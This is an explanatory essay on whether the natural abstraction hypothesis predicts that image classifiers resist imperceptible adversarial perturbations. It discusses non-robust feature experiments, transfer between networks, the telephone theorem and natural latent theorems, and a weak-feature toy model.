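# Whether the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts robustness to imperceptible perturbations

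## What does the hypothesis claim, and which finding seems to contradict it?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is at its core the conjecture that things in the physical world have low-dimensional summaries that capture what matters far away from them, that human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of learning systems, including artificial neural networks, converge on these same summaries. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), proposed it and published a plan for testing it in April 2021. It is appealing largely because, if a network and a person divide up the world in much the same way, people can hope to find their own concepts inside the network and state its goals in those terms.

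Image classifiers, which are networks that take in a picture and output a label, seem to contradict the hypothesis. For more than a decade, researchers have known how to change the pixel values in a photograph of a dog, by amounts that nobody notices, so that a classifier labels it "cat". A system with the human concept of a dog might be expected to avoid that mistake. Whether the hypothesis implies this is hard to settle, and we first need to know what Wentworth meant by an abstraction.

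### Summaries of what matters far away

A gear in a gearbox consists of an enormous number of atoms, each with its own position and velocity. To predict what the other gears will do, an engineer needs only the gear's angle of rotation. The jitter of individual atoms has no traceable effect on distant gears because noise in the parts between them wipes it out, while the effect of the angle persists. The angle is an abstraction of the gear, a single number that replaces all that atomic detail but keeps the information relevant to distant parts of the machine.

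In *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Callum McDougall (2021) describes a high-dimensional X that influences a distant Y through noisy intermediaries Z. The abstraction is a function f(X) that captures everything about X that gets through to Y. It depends on X alone because the same summary has to serve for every distant Y. For example, an astronomer can use the same point-mass approximation of a star for any planet orbiting it. Wentworth's definition in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* is more general. Each variable in a system has a set of neighbours, which may be in space, time or a graph, and a summary of the variable must contain all the information relevant to anything outside that neighbourhood.

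"Low-dimensional" means that a few numbers are enough to describe an object. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth used a water bottle as the example. Six numbers give the bottle's position and orientation, and an open lid adds a few more. The total is in the low double digits at most, though the bottle contains roughly 10²³ particles.

The hypothesis has three sub-claims, which McDougall lists under Wentworth's names. Abstractability is the claim that the information relevant far away from a system is much lower-dimensional than the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that these low-dimensional summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures (ways of building a learning system, brains included) come to use approximately the same abstractions.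 Any one of these could be false while the other two are true. For example, the world might compress into summaries that no human language has words for. Or different kinds of network might share abstractions that differ from the ones people use, which is the possibility that matters most here.

The hypothesis can be read in several ways. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked which agents it covers, Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not address this yet. On McDougall's reading, AI systems will form human-like abstractions only if they start from similar prior knowledge. Wentworth disagreed, because he expected the data to outweigh the prior across an extremely wide range of starting points. John Maxwell, in the same discussion, suggested a weaker version in which the world offers a limited number of useful abstractions and different learners may draw on different ones. *Natural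 Abstractions* (2023), a later critical review, reduces the hypothesis to the statement that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. Wentworth's mathematical work has since moved on to "natural latents", hidden variables that satisfy two exact conditions, and the consequences of those conditions have to be settled by proof rather than by interpreting the hypothesis's informal wording.

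### Small changes and fragile features

A computer represents a colour image as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. A perturbation is a second list δ of the same length, which an attacker adds to the first. Researchers usually limit its size in one of two ways. The L-infinity bound lets no number change by more than ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale that image files typically use. The L2 bound caps the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and so limits the total change across the image. For a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 numbers, an attacker who spreads an L2 perturbation of 0.5 evenly changes each number by about 0.009, or a little over two steps out of 255.

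An imperceptible perturbation is a change that people do not notice, and the bound on its size is a proxy for this. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it while people see no relevant change.

"Imperceptible" should mean that people do not notice the change and keep their answer, not that the change has no effect on the visual system. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, reports that images built to fool networks also affect the human brain. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and were correct at well above chance for most of the images.

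Why do such perturbations exist at all? Many researchers had treated them as defects of the networks, products of overfitting or of the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the cause lies at least partly in the data, and they began by defining their terms. Take a task with two classes, and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature f is any function from images to real numbers, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1; it could measure, for instance, how furry an image is. The feature is useful if

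E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where the average runs over the natural distribution, the distribution of unaltered images from which training and test data come. In words, f correlates with the correct label. The feature is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has done the worst that the bound allows to each image separately:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is a useful feature that fails this second condition. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label.

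A linear feature shows how both can be true. Let w be a faint pattern, scaled to length 1, and suppose the strength of w in an image has standard deviation s across natural images. The feature f measures this strength, rescaled to have standard deviation 1. The most damaging perturbation of L2 length ε points along w or against it, and it lowers y · f(x) by exactly ε/s on every image. The average of y · f(x), which is the feature's correlation ρ with the label, therefore falls to ρ − ε/s. With ε = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the attacker can move the feature by five standard deviations, and since ρ can't exceed 1, the average becomes negative for every such feature. So a pattern is fragile when natural images vary little along it, even if it tracks the label well.

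Ordinary training does not steer a network away from these features. It adjusts the network to reduce its average error on the training images, and features that correlate equally well with the correct label are equally useful for that. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

### The relabelling experiment

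Definitions do not show that real photographs contain useful non-robust features, or that networks learn them. For that Ilyas and colleagues devised an experiment which has since become the standard reference. They ran it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals. The procedure was this:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50 (a widely used type of convolutional network), on the original images.
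2. For each training image they picked a target class t. In one version they drew t at random. In the other they always took the next class on the list, so that all images of one class received the same wrong target.
3. They searched for the perturbation that would make the classifier output t, staying within an L2 bound of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet.
4. They stored the perturbed image with t as its label and threw the true label away.
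5. They trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled images, in the ordinary way, and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

To a person, the images in the new training set look nearly identical to the originals, and the next-class rule makes every label wrong. A person would therefore expect a network trained on this set to be useless. The test accuracies were as follows.

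| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because its ten classes are equal in size, so random guessing scores 10%. In Restricted ImageNet, dogs account for 118 of the 203 underlying ImageNet classes, so a network that always output "dog" would score about 58% unless the researchers balanced the test set. This imbalance makes 64.4% less impressive, but it does not account for the results, because neither relabelling would teach a network to favour dogs.

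The two versions of the experiment are not equally strong. With random labels, features that people can see should carry almost no information about t, but they can still carry a little. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.1. The attack cannot flip the feature, but it can move it slightly towards the target each time, and a new network could learn from that consistent shift. Gabriel Goh, who raised the point, found that this kind of leakage does yield a small amount of test accuracy.

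The next-class version closes the gap, because there the visible features are paired with the wrong labels. If every dog is labelled "cat", a person would learn to call dogs cats. A network that learned the same way would get nearly every test image wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right. When Ilyas and colleagues scored it against the shifted labels, counting "cat" as correct for a dog, it got only 16.2% right. Both kinds of feature fitted the training labels, and the network relied more on the ones that people do not see.

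As a control, they rebuilt the training set with perturbations computed against a classifier that had gone through adversarial training (training on the worst perturbation within a bound, instead of on unaltered images alone). Such a classifier makes little use of non-robust features, so perturbations aimed at it should not carry many. The new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, because it had learned to call dogs cats. This contrast makes it hard to attribute the original result to a quirk of the relabelling procedure.

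The networks from the random and next-class versions scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new test images that other researchers collected later, so overfitting to a much-used test set does not explain the results either.

The same team also ran the reverse experiment, rewriting the training images so that, as nearly as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network remained predictive. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 48.2% under perturbations of L2 length up to 0.25, compared with about 95% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. The data therefore contain features that survive small perturbations and support a fairly good classifier, but ordinary training on the original images produces networks that also rely on others.

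### Agreement among networks, but not with people

The finding most relevant to the hypothesis is that adversarial examples transfer between networks. A perturbation computed against one network often fools another with a different architecture and a separately drawn training set. Transfer is expected if the perturbations exploit predictive patterns in the data, because any network trained on similar data is likely to have found similar patterns. It would be surprising if the perturbations exploited accidents of a single network.

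To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class training set they had built against a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on the true test labels, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinarily trained networks of that architecture. Five architectures are weak evidence for a trend, but a result by Preetum Nakkiran supports it for perturbations that don't transfer. Nakkiran designed such perturbations, and new networks could learn nothing useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues report that this case fits the same trendline well.

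Independently trained networks of varied design converge on predictive features that people do not use and cannot see. This is difficult for the natural abstraction hypothesis to explain because convergence seems to hold among the networks, as Wentworth's claim predicts, but human-compatibility seems to fail for part of what they converge on. A defender cannot dismiss the features as noise, because according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, they carry useful information reliably present in real-world data, whatever the reason people fail to recognise them.

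How serious a problem this is for the hypothesis depends on what the features are, which is disputed. Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran's perturbations, which don't transfer between networks, are also adversarial examples, and Engstrom and colleagues accept them as "bugs" in the ordinary sense. These have no obvious bearing on what networks converge on. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network packs in more features than it has neurons to keep them apart. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether noise-like features that help with one classification task should count as useful more broadly, which is a question about the choice of training objective.

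*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless artefacts of the dataset. This is the suggestion most favourable to Wentworth. If it is right, the networks are detecting parts of familiar objects in a brittle way, which is a much smaller departure from human concepts than a separate vocabulary of invisible patterns would be. The next-class result does not decide between these explanations, because it shows that the features are predictive and fragile but not what in the world they respond to.

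The word "concept" is often used for two different things. From here on, a concept is the variable that a system represents, such as the species of the animal in a picture, and a detector is the function the system uses to read that variable off its input. Two systems can share a concept and use different detectors, as when one birdwatcher recognizes a chiffchaff by its song and another by its plumage. Wentworth's sub-claims, as he words them, are about concepts, but an adversarial example is in the first place evidence about a detector. Much of the dispute is about whether this difference is enough to reconcile the hypothesis with adversarial examples.

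### McDougall's reply

McDougall's December 2021 survey of evidence for and against the hypothesis is the earliest sustained attempt to relate it to robustness to imperceptible perturbations. McDougall describes the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues and grants that "on the surface" they seem to count strongly against the hypothesis, but denies that they challenge it significantly.

The argument uses a simplified model from the same 2019 paper, in which two classes are elongated clouds of points with the same shape, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. An ordinary classifier draws the line that best separates the clouds. When the clouds are long and thin, this line can pass very close to their centres, because points vary little in the thin direction and even a small difference there is strong evidence about the class. A small push in that direction then moves a point across the line. Adversarial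 training makes the classifier behave as if the clouds were rounder, which turns the line closer to perpendicular to the path between the centres. McDougall finds this new line more natural and concludes that the geometry of the input data had led the ordinary classifier to misidentify the dimensions that matter to people. On this view, non-robust features belong in the "valley of confused abstractions", a supposed middle range of capability where networks' concepts are harder for people to recognise than those of simpler or stronger models.

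The diagnosis does not quite fit the model it comes from. In that model, the ordinary classifier recovers the true centres and shape of the clouds, and its line is the most accurate one available on unaltered data, so it has not confused anything. A more capable learner with the same data and goal would draw the same line. The reason to prefer the other line is that people care about a certain notion of closeness between images. Ilyas and colleagues make this point when they describe adversarial examples as a fundamentally human phenomenon. McDougall also mentions the agreement between different architectures only in passing, although it is the part of the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis.

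McDougall concedes to Ilyas and colleagues that models will need human priors built into their training to be both robust and interpretable, and adds that more data of the same sort would probably not solve the problem, because the kind of data is what matters. This narrows the hypothesis, which would then predict convergence on human concepts in systems whose experience resembles human experience in the relevant ways. A classifier trained on labelled still photographs may not be one of them.

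### What "predicts robustness" could mean

McDougall's post moves between several issues without distinguishing them, and later discussion has tended to do the same. One is whether the hypothesis entails robustness, in which case a fragile classifier would refute it. None of the three sub-claims mentions perturbations or worst cases, and words like "approximately" and "a wide variety" are loose enough for a defender to argue that a fragile classifier is consistent with them. Any entailment would therefore have to come from the theorems.

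A hypothesis can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it, and Wentworth made a similar point in the AXRP interview. He argued that optimal performance alone does not force a system to use natural abstractions, since an optimal system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, but that selection for strategies that keep working when the data change a little should favour them. This ties natural abstractions to a kind of robustness, but robustness to modest changes in the data is a much weaker requirement than robustness to the worst perturbation an attacker can find.

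Observed fragility can be real but fairly weak evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary training would produce robust classifiers with probability 30% if the hypothesis were true and 10% if it were false. Finding robust classifiers would then triple the odds in its favour, while finding fragile ones would multiply the odds by 0.7/0.9, reducing them by about a fifth.

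Ilyas and colleagues found that separately trained networks agree on predictive features that people do not see. Someone who considers fragile classifiers unremarkable could still have trouble explaining this agreement. How strongly it counts against the hypothesis depends on whether those networks had the data, training objective and capability that the hypothesis assumes.

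## Do the theorems behind the hypothesis imply robustness?

The theorems do not imply robustness to imperceptible perturbations, because they concern probabilities and entropies over the inputs the world ordinarily supplies, while this robustness depends on the worst input within some distance of an ordinary one. The theorems do involve a different kind of robustness, which is easy to mistake for this one. To show the difference, we take the results in the order Wentworth reached them and then apply them to a numerical example.

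### What survives a long chain

The telephone theorem is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) treats physical influence in the same way. Suppose someone tries to infer a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The heat passes through successive layers of air, and each layer responds only to its neighbours. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest. Given the layer's exact state, the toaster provides no further information about the air beyond it. Each layer encloses all the earlier ones, so they form a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … with the toaster as M₀.

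The proof tracks the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ, the number of bits that the nth layer reveals about the toaster. No step in the chain can add information about the toaster (the data processing inequality), so this number never rises. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and far enough along the chain each step loses almost nothing. The information that remains by then must pass from layer to layer almost perfectly.

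Perfect transmission has a strict condition. Two successive layers hold exactly the same information about M₀ only if some function of one always equals some function of the other,

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

and the shared value carries everything that either layer reveals about M₀. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. In a sealed box of gas, with snapshots at successive times as the layers, the constraints are the conservation of energy, of the number of molecules and of volume. Collisions scramble everything else, which is why a physicist can describe the gas by a few such numbers.

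The constraint may also become exact only in the limit, an exception that matters for robustness. Wentworth's example is a piece of string. Someone cuts two copies, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on, so that round n has 2ⁿ strings. No string exactly matches its parent, but the average length in each round preserves some information about the original length indefinitely, because the new errors largely cancel and the average changes less and less. Wentworth suspects that all constraints holding only in the limit are averages of roughly this kind.

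Such an average is very stable under natural noise but has no protection against a coordinated change. By the twentieth round there are about a million strings, and ordinary copying errors move their average by about σ/1,000. If someone trims σ/10 from every string, a tenth of the typical error in a single cut, the average moves by σ/10, about a hundred times as much as copying errors move it. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes the errors are independent, and independent errors practically never all point the same way.

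*Natural Abstractions*, the 2023 review, formally proves the telephone theorem but notes that fₙ can always be the whole probability distribution of M₀ given Mₙ. Nothing in the proof makes that distribution simple, so the theorem doesn't imply abstractability, the claim that the summaries are low-dimensional. The infinite limit is also a poor guide to everyday concepts. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy. The theorem also concerns what reaches distant places from an object, while a classifier has to infer the object from the pixels it receives.

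### Information found in many places

The summary in the telephone theorem depends on which chain of blankets one chooses. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth (2022) tries to remove this dependence by starting from the intuition that an abstraction is something people can learn from many separate places. For example, any patch of a spinning gear, even one of about a hundred atoms, gives a fair estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning, but the exact motion of one atom can't be learned from anywhere else.

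The formal definition uses a procedure called resampling, which starts with a set of variables whose joint distribution is known. Each step discards one variable's value and draws a new one from its distribution given all the others. This is repeated many times, with different variables. The redundant information is whatever one can still learn about the initial values from the final ones.

The simplest example is a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, either one can be restored from the other whenever it is discarded, so the result survives forever. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each round has roughly a 20% chance of losing the original result, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about it is left. Repeated measurements of a stick's length fall in between. Their average drifts a little at each step, but more measurements make the drift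 slower, so with enough of them the length is effectively conserved.

Wentworth's main result is that parts of the system that are far apart are independent given everything resampling conserves, whichever sequence of nested blankets defines "far apart". For someone who knows the gear's rotation, learning how the atoms on one side rattle doesn't help predict how the atoms on the other side rattle. The same summary would therefore work for every distant observer.

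The result is less well established than the telephone theorem. Wentworth aimed only for "physics-level rigor". In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, resampling eventually erases everything, so the argument requires an infinite system, and Wentworth leaves open how to take the limits. According to *Natural Abstractions*, he has since said that the proof of a supporting theorem, about interactions staying local, is incorrect.

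Redundancy also depends on how one divides the system into variables. *Natural Abstractions* describes two particles that are always either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Their positions contain redundant information, because each reveals the sign of the other. There is no redundancy if the variables are instead the centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles, although physicists use both descriptions. Whether a concept in an image counts as redundant can therefore depend on whether the variables are patches of pixels or something else.

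### Natural latents

The current version of the theory avoids infinite limits. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two idealised learners, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same observations. A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe directly but uses in the model to explain the observations. Alice and Bob may use quite different latents, and Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he has chosen.

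A natural latent Λ for two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂, satisfies two conditions. Mediation holds if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Redundancy holds if each part alone determines Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of the gas. We can estimate it from either chunk, and once we know it, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in the other.

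By the central theorem, "mediator determines redund", a latent Λ that satisfies mediation determines any latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy over the same data. This is because Λ′ can be recovered from each part of the data, so the parts share its value, and Λ accounts for everything they share.

Natural latents therefore guarantee translatability. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob can use, provided that Bob's latent also mediates and that the two learners assign the same probabilities to the observations. Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially screens X₁ off from X₂, or he could use X₂. For the guarantee to cover both cases, Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

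Exact natural latents are rare, so the approximate versions carry most of the weight. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss. Write H(Λ′|X₁) for the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after someone sees X₁, and I(X₁; X₂|Λ) for the information that X₁ and X₂ share beyond what Λ accounts for. The theorem then becomes

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

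The right-hand side is the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof of the bound in this form. Knowing X₁ leaves at most H(Λ′|X₁) bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The information X₁ adds about Λ′ beyond Λ exceeds the information X₁ shares with X₂ given Λ by at most H(Λ′|X₂) bits. That shared information is at most the mediation error.

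Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always match, and seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

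The 2025 theorem requires each part of the data to determine the latent, at least approximately. An earlier, "stochastic" version required only that, given one part, the other provide no further information about the latent, which could remain uncertain. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell argued that whenever a stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable errors, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. In *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (August 2026), Lorell, working with large language models, replaced it with a proof checked by the software Lean. Going from the stochastic latent to the deterministic one increases the total error by a factor of at most 1,771, a bound that contributors later cut to 96. The theory now covers more cases, but its errors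 are still averages over the same distribution.

Two assumptions limit what these theorems can tell us about people and image classifiers. One is that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that near agreement is not enough. For example, two learners might model a channel that takes in a million bits and puts out a million. The first is almost certain that the output copies the input, the second is almost certain that the two are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their distributions are only about 50 bits apart, which is tiny compared with a million. But the first learner has a natural latent that contains all million bits, and the second has an empty one. The same post offers a partial repair, with an error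 bound that grows with the number of variables. In any case, an ordinary image classifier assigns probabilities to labels rather than to pictures, so it does not obviously have a distribution for a person to agree with.

The other assumption is that both learners use latents that mediate. Wentworth and Lorell offer the intuition that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to pass information through natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that mediate, but they do not prove it. As *Natural Abstractions* noted two years earlier, no theorem yet shows that training or evolution produces systems that use natural abstractions.

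### Averages over ordinary inputs

Even if we grant all these assumptions, the conclusion is about averages. The redundancy error H(Λ|X₁) is an average over the possible values of X₁, weighted by their probability. A value that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to this error, however misleading it would be if someone produced it on purpose. The mediation error is also a probability-weighted average.

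In the coin example, the average uncertainty of 0.058 bits comes from a small range of biases. For most biases, one batch of flips is enough to predict the majority in the other almost with certainty. For biases within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of the range, it is almost no help, and the uncertainty is close to a full bit. An opponent who could choose the coin would always choose one with a bias in this small range, and the theorem would still be true.

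Robustness to perturbations puts the opponent into the definition. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the two aims side by side. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a penalty for a classifier's answer on input x when the correct label is y. Ordinary training tries to make

E[L(x, y)]

small, and robust training tries to make

E[max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y)]

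small. Both are averages over natural inputs, but the second contains the same worst-case step as the definition of a robustly useful feature. Nothing in the telephone theorem, the resampling result or the natural latent theorems has such a step. None of them has a δ, or a notion of one input being near another.

Wentworth and Lorell use the word "robust" in two other senses. Their theorems are robust to approximation, meaning that small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the conclusion. They also expect systems that need to reason "in ways robust to individual inputs" to track natural latents. This second sense does offer protection against missing data, because if every part of the data reveals Λ, a system can lose some parts and still recover Λ from the rest. An imperceptible perturbation is a different threat because it slightly changes nearly all the parts instead of removing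 some.

### Ten thousand weak features

A model from Tsipras and colleagues, with numbers chosen here for easy arithmetic, shows that one kind of robustness can exist without the other. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input consists of 10,000 features that are independent given y, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1. Each feature is therefore only weakly correlated with the label.

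Guessing y from the sign of a single feature is right about 54% of the time, and seeing the feature's value removes less than a hundredth of a bit of uncertainty about y. So y is not a natural latent over the features taken one at a time. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones, as when they treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two blocks of 500. Here we can divide the features into four blocks of 2,500.

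The average of 2,500 features still has mean 0.1y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√2,500 = 0.02. Its mean is therefore five standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the wrong label only about 3 times in 10 million. Given this error rate, Fano's inequality implies that a block leaves at most about 0.000007 bits of uncertainty about y.

Both conditions for a natural latent therefore hold almost perfectly over the four blocks. Mediation is exact because the features are independent given y, and the redundancy error is below 0.00001 bits. If Alice uses y and Bob uses any other latent that exactly mediates between the blocks, Bob's latent must determine y to within 0.00002 bits. Alice and Bob also agree exactly on the probabilities of the observations, as the theorem requires, so this is a very strong case of two systems sharing a concept.

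If an attacker subtracts 0.2y from every feature, each feature moves by only a fifth of its noise's standard deviation. Someone who knew the true label and saw one feature would guess correctly whether it had been shifted only about 54% of the time. But the mean of every feature has changed from 0.1y to −0.1y. The average of all 10,000 features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean has moved from ten standard deviations on the correct side of zero to ten on the wrong side. A detector that predicts y from the sign of this average was almost always right before the attack and is now almost always wrong.

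Redundancy does not help here, because the perturbation makes small changes throughout all four blocks. After the shift, each block points to the wrong label as strongly as it pointed to the right one before, so comparing the blocks reveals no disagreement. Redundancy would help against other attacks. If the attacker deleted three whole blocks, the fourth would still give the right label with an error rate of 3 in 10 million. If the attacker completely rewrote one block, a majority vote across the four would still give the right label.

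The shifted input has exactly the distribution of an ordinary input from the opposite class, so the attack cannot be detected from the features alone. This input almost never occurs in nature with its true label, so the combination contributes almost nothing to the redundancy error. Using a different classifier on the same features would not help, because any classifier that is right on 99% of natural inputs is right on only 1% of shifted ones.

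So the conditions for a natural latent can hold almost exactly while robustness fails completely. A small change to the example shows that the two properties are independent. If every feature is multiplied by 10 and the attacker's limit stays at 0.2, each block carries the same information about y as before, so y is just as natural. But the shift now moves the overall average only from 1 to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the detector still works. Relabeling a variable's values one for one leaves entropy and mutual information unchanged but can change distances. A theorem stated purely in terms of information therefore can't have a conclusion about distances without an added premise about them.

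A change of coordinates can also remove the redundancy without changing the fragility. We can rotate the original features into 10,000 new coordinates, where the first is the sum of the features divided by 100 and the others are contrasts between features and carry no information about y. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances, so the same perturbation, with an L2 length of 20, still reverses the answer. But if we divide the new coordinates into four blocks, only the block containing the first coordinate carries any information about y. This is the two-particle problem from *Natural Abstractions* in 10,000 dimensions.

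### How much the example says about photographs

The example is enough to disprove the implication, but it is much weaker as a model of why real classifiers fail. Its features are independent given the label, unlike patches of a photograph. Two patches of a dog share the lighting, the colour of the coat and the camera angle, none of which the label "dog" determines. The class label therefore doesn't mediate between patches of a real photograph, and if some natural latent does, it probably contains much more than the label. The example also doesn't show whether real images contain thousands of weak features that an attacker can push in the same direction.

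In the example, there is also no observer who can resist the attack, as people can with photographs. The full model of Tsipras and colleagues makes such an observer possible by adding a feature that equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and otherwise equals its opposite. A shift of 0.2 can't turn +1 into −1, so a detector that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack. A detector that pools the weak features scores nearly 100% without the attack and nearly zero with it. They prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in their model, because any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − d has an accuracy of at most p/(1 − p) × d under attack. With p at 95%, an ordinary accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% under attack. This limit follows from the distribution of the data, so more training data would not change it.

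Adding the strong feature to one of the four blocks leaves y as natural a latent as before. The theorems fix the concept, up to a small error, but don't determine which detector a system uses to read it. Redundancy requires only that some function recovers y from each block. Many functions do this equally well on natural inputs but give different outputs on perturbed ones. The theorems also don't distinguish functions that are easy to compute from those that are practically impossible to compute. *Natural Abstractions* makes this point with one-way permutations from cryptography, which preserve all the information in a message while making it practically impossible to read.

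The model also reproduces the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, as Tsipras and colleagues point out, because every classifier that ordinary training produces on it combines the same weak features. The same cause can therefore make networks agree and make them all fragile, so agreeing on a concept does not protect them from adversarial examples.

The evidence that real data resemble the model is suggestive but thin. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits simple enough for linear classifiers. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. When they trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only the well-correlated pixels, it was robust without adversarial training, and adding weaker pixels raised its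 accuracy but lowered its robustness. These results fit the model, though handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs of animals. They also note that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features to which people are insensitive. In the model, an observer who used only the strong feature would also score slightly below the networks on ordinary inputs, but the perturbations would not affect that observer's score.

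## Should abstractions defined by relevance at a distance leave out pixel-level features?

The theorems leave open which detector a system uses, and Wentworth's definition of an abstraction doesn't narrow the choice. Under that definition, an abstraction keeps only what matters far away, so a concept should leave out a faint pattern of pixels. But this doesn't show that the detector for that concept ignores the pattern, even in a system that has converged on natural abstractions, or that the system's answers will stay the same when an attacker changes it.

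A cat affects its surroundings in a few persistent ways, such as keeping mice out of the house and making allergic visitors sneeze. The exact angle of each hair on its back makes no traceable difference to these effects, because noise swamps its influence within a short distance, as in the telephone theorem. A summary of the cat that serves every distant purpose can therefore omit the angles. If the hairs leave a faint pattern in a photograph, the pattern records a detail that the summary omits, so it is not part of the concept "cat". According to the hypothesis, a wide variety of learners arrive at this same summary, and a learner that has done so does not need the pattern. By this argument, a classifier whose answer changes with the pattern has failed to converge on the summary.

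### What a detail affects and what it reveals

The pattern can still be useful to the learner. The noise argument is about what the hairs affect, but a classifier must work out from the pixels alone what was in front of the camera, so it needs to know what the pattern indicates. Similarly, a barometer's needle has no effect on the weather and isn't part of the definition of a storm, but a sailor can use it to tell whether a storm is coming.

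Let S be the species, V the features of the picture that people can see, P the faint pattern, and Y anything far away that someone might want to predict. The pattern is outside the concept if

I(P; Y | S) = 0,

which means that for someone who knows the species, the pattern adds no information about distant things. The pattern is useful to a detector if

I(P; S | V) > 0,

which means that it adds information about the species beyond what the visible features provide. Both conditions can hold at once. Suppose the visible shapes in a blurred photograph favour a cat over a dog at odds of 3 to 2. The photograph also contains a faint texture that is four times as common in pictures of dogs, and that is independent of the visible shapes for any given species. The odds become 3 to 8, so the animal is a dog with a probability of about 73%. Anyone who wants to predict whether it will bark at the postman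 should use the texture. Anyone who already knows that it is a dog can ignore it.

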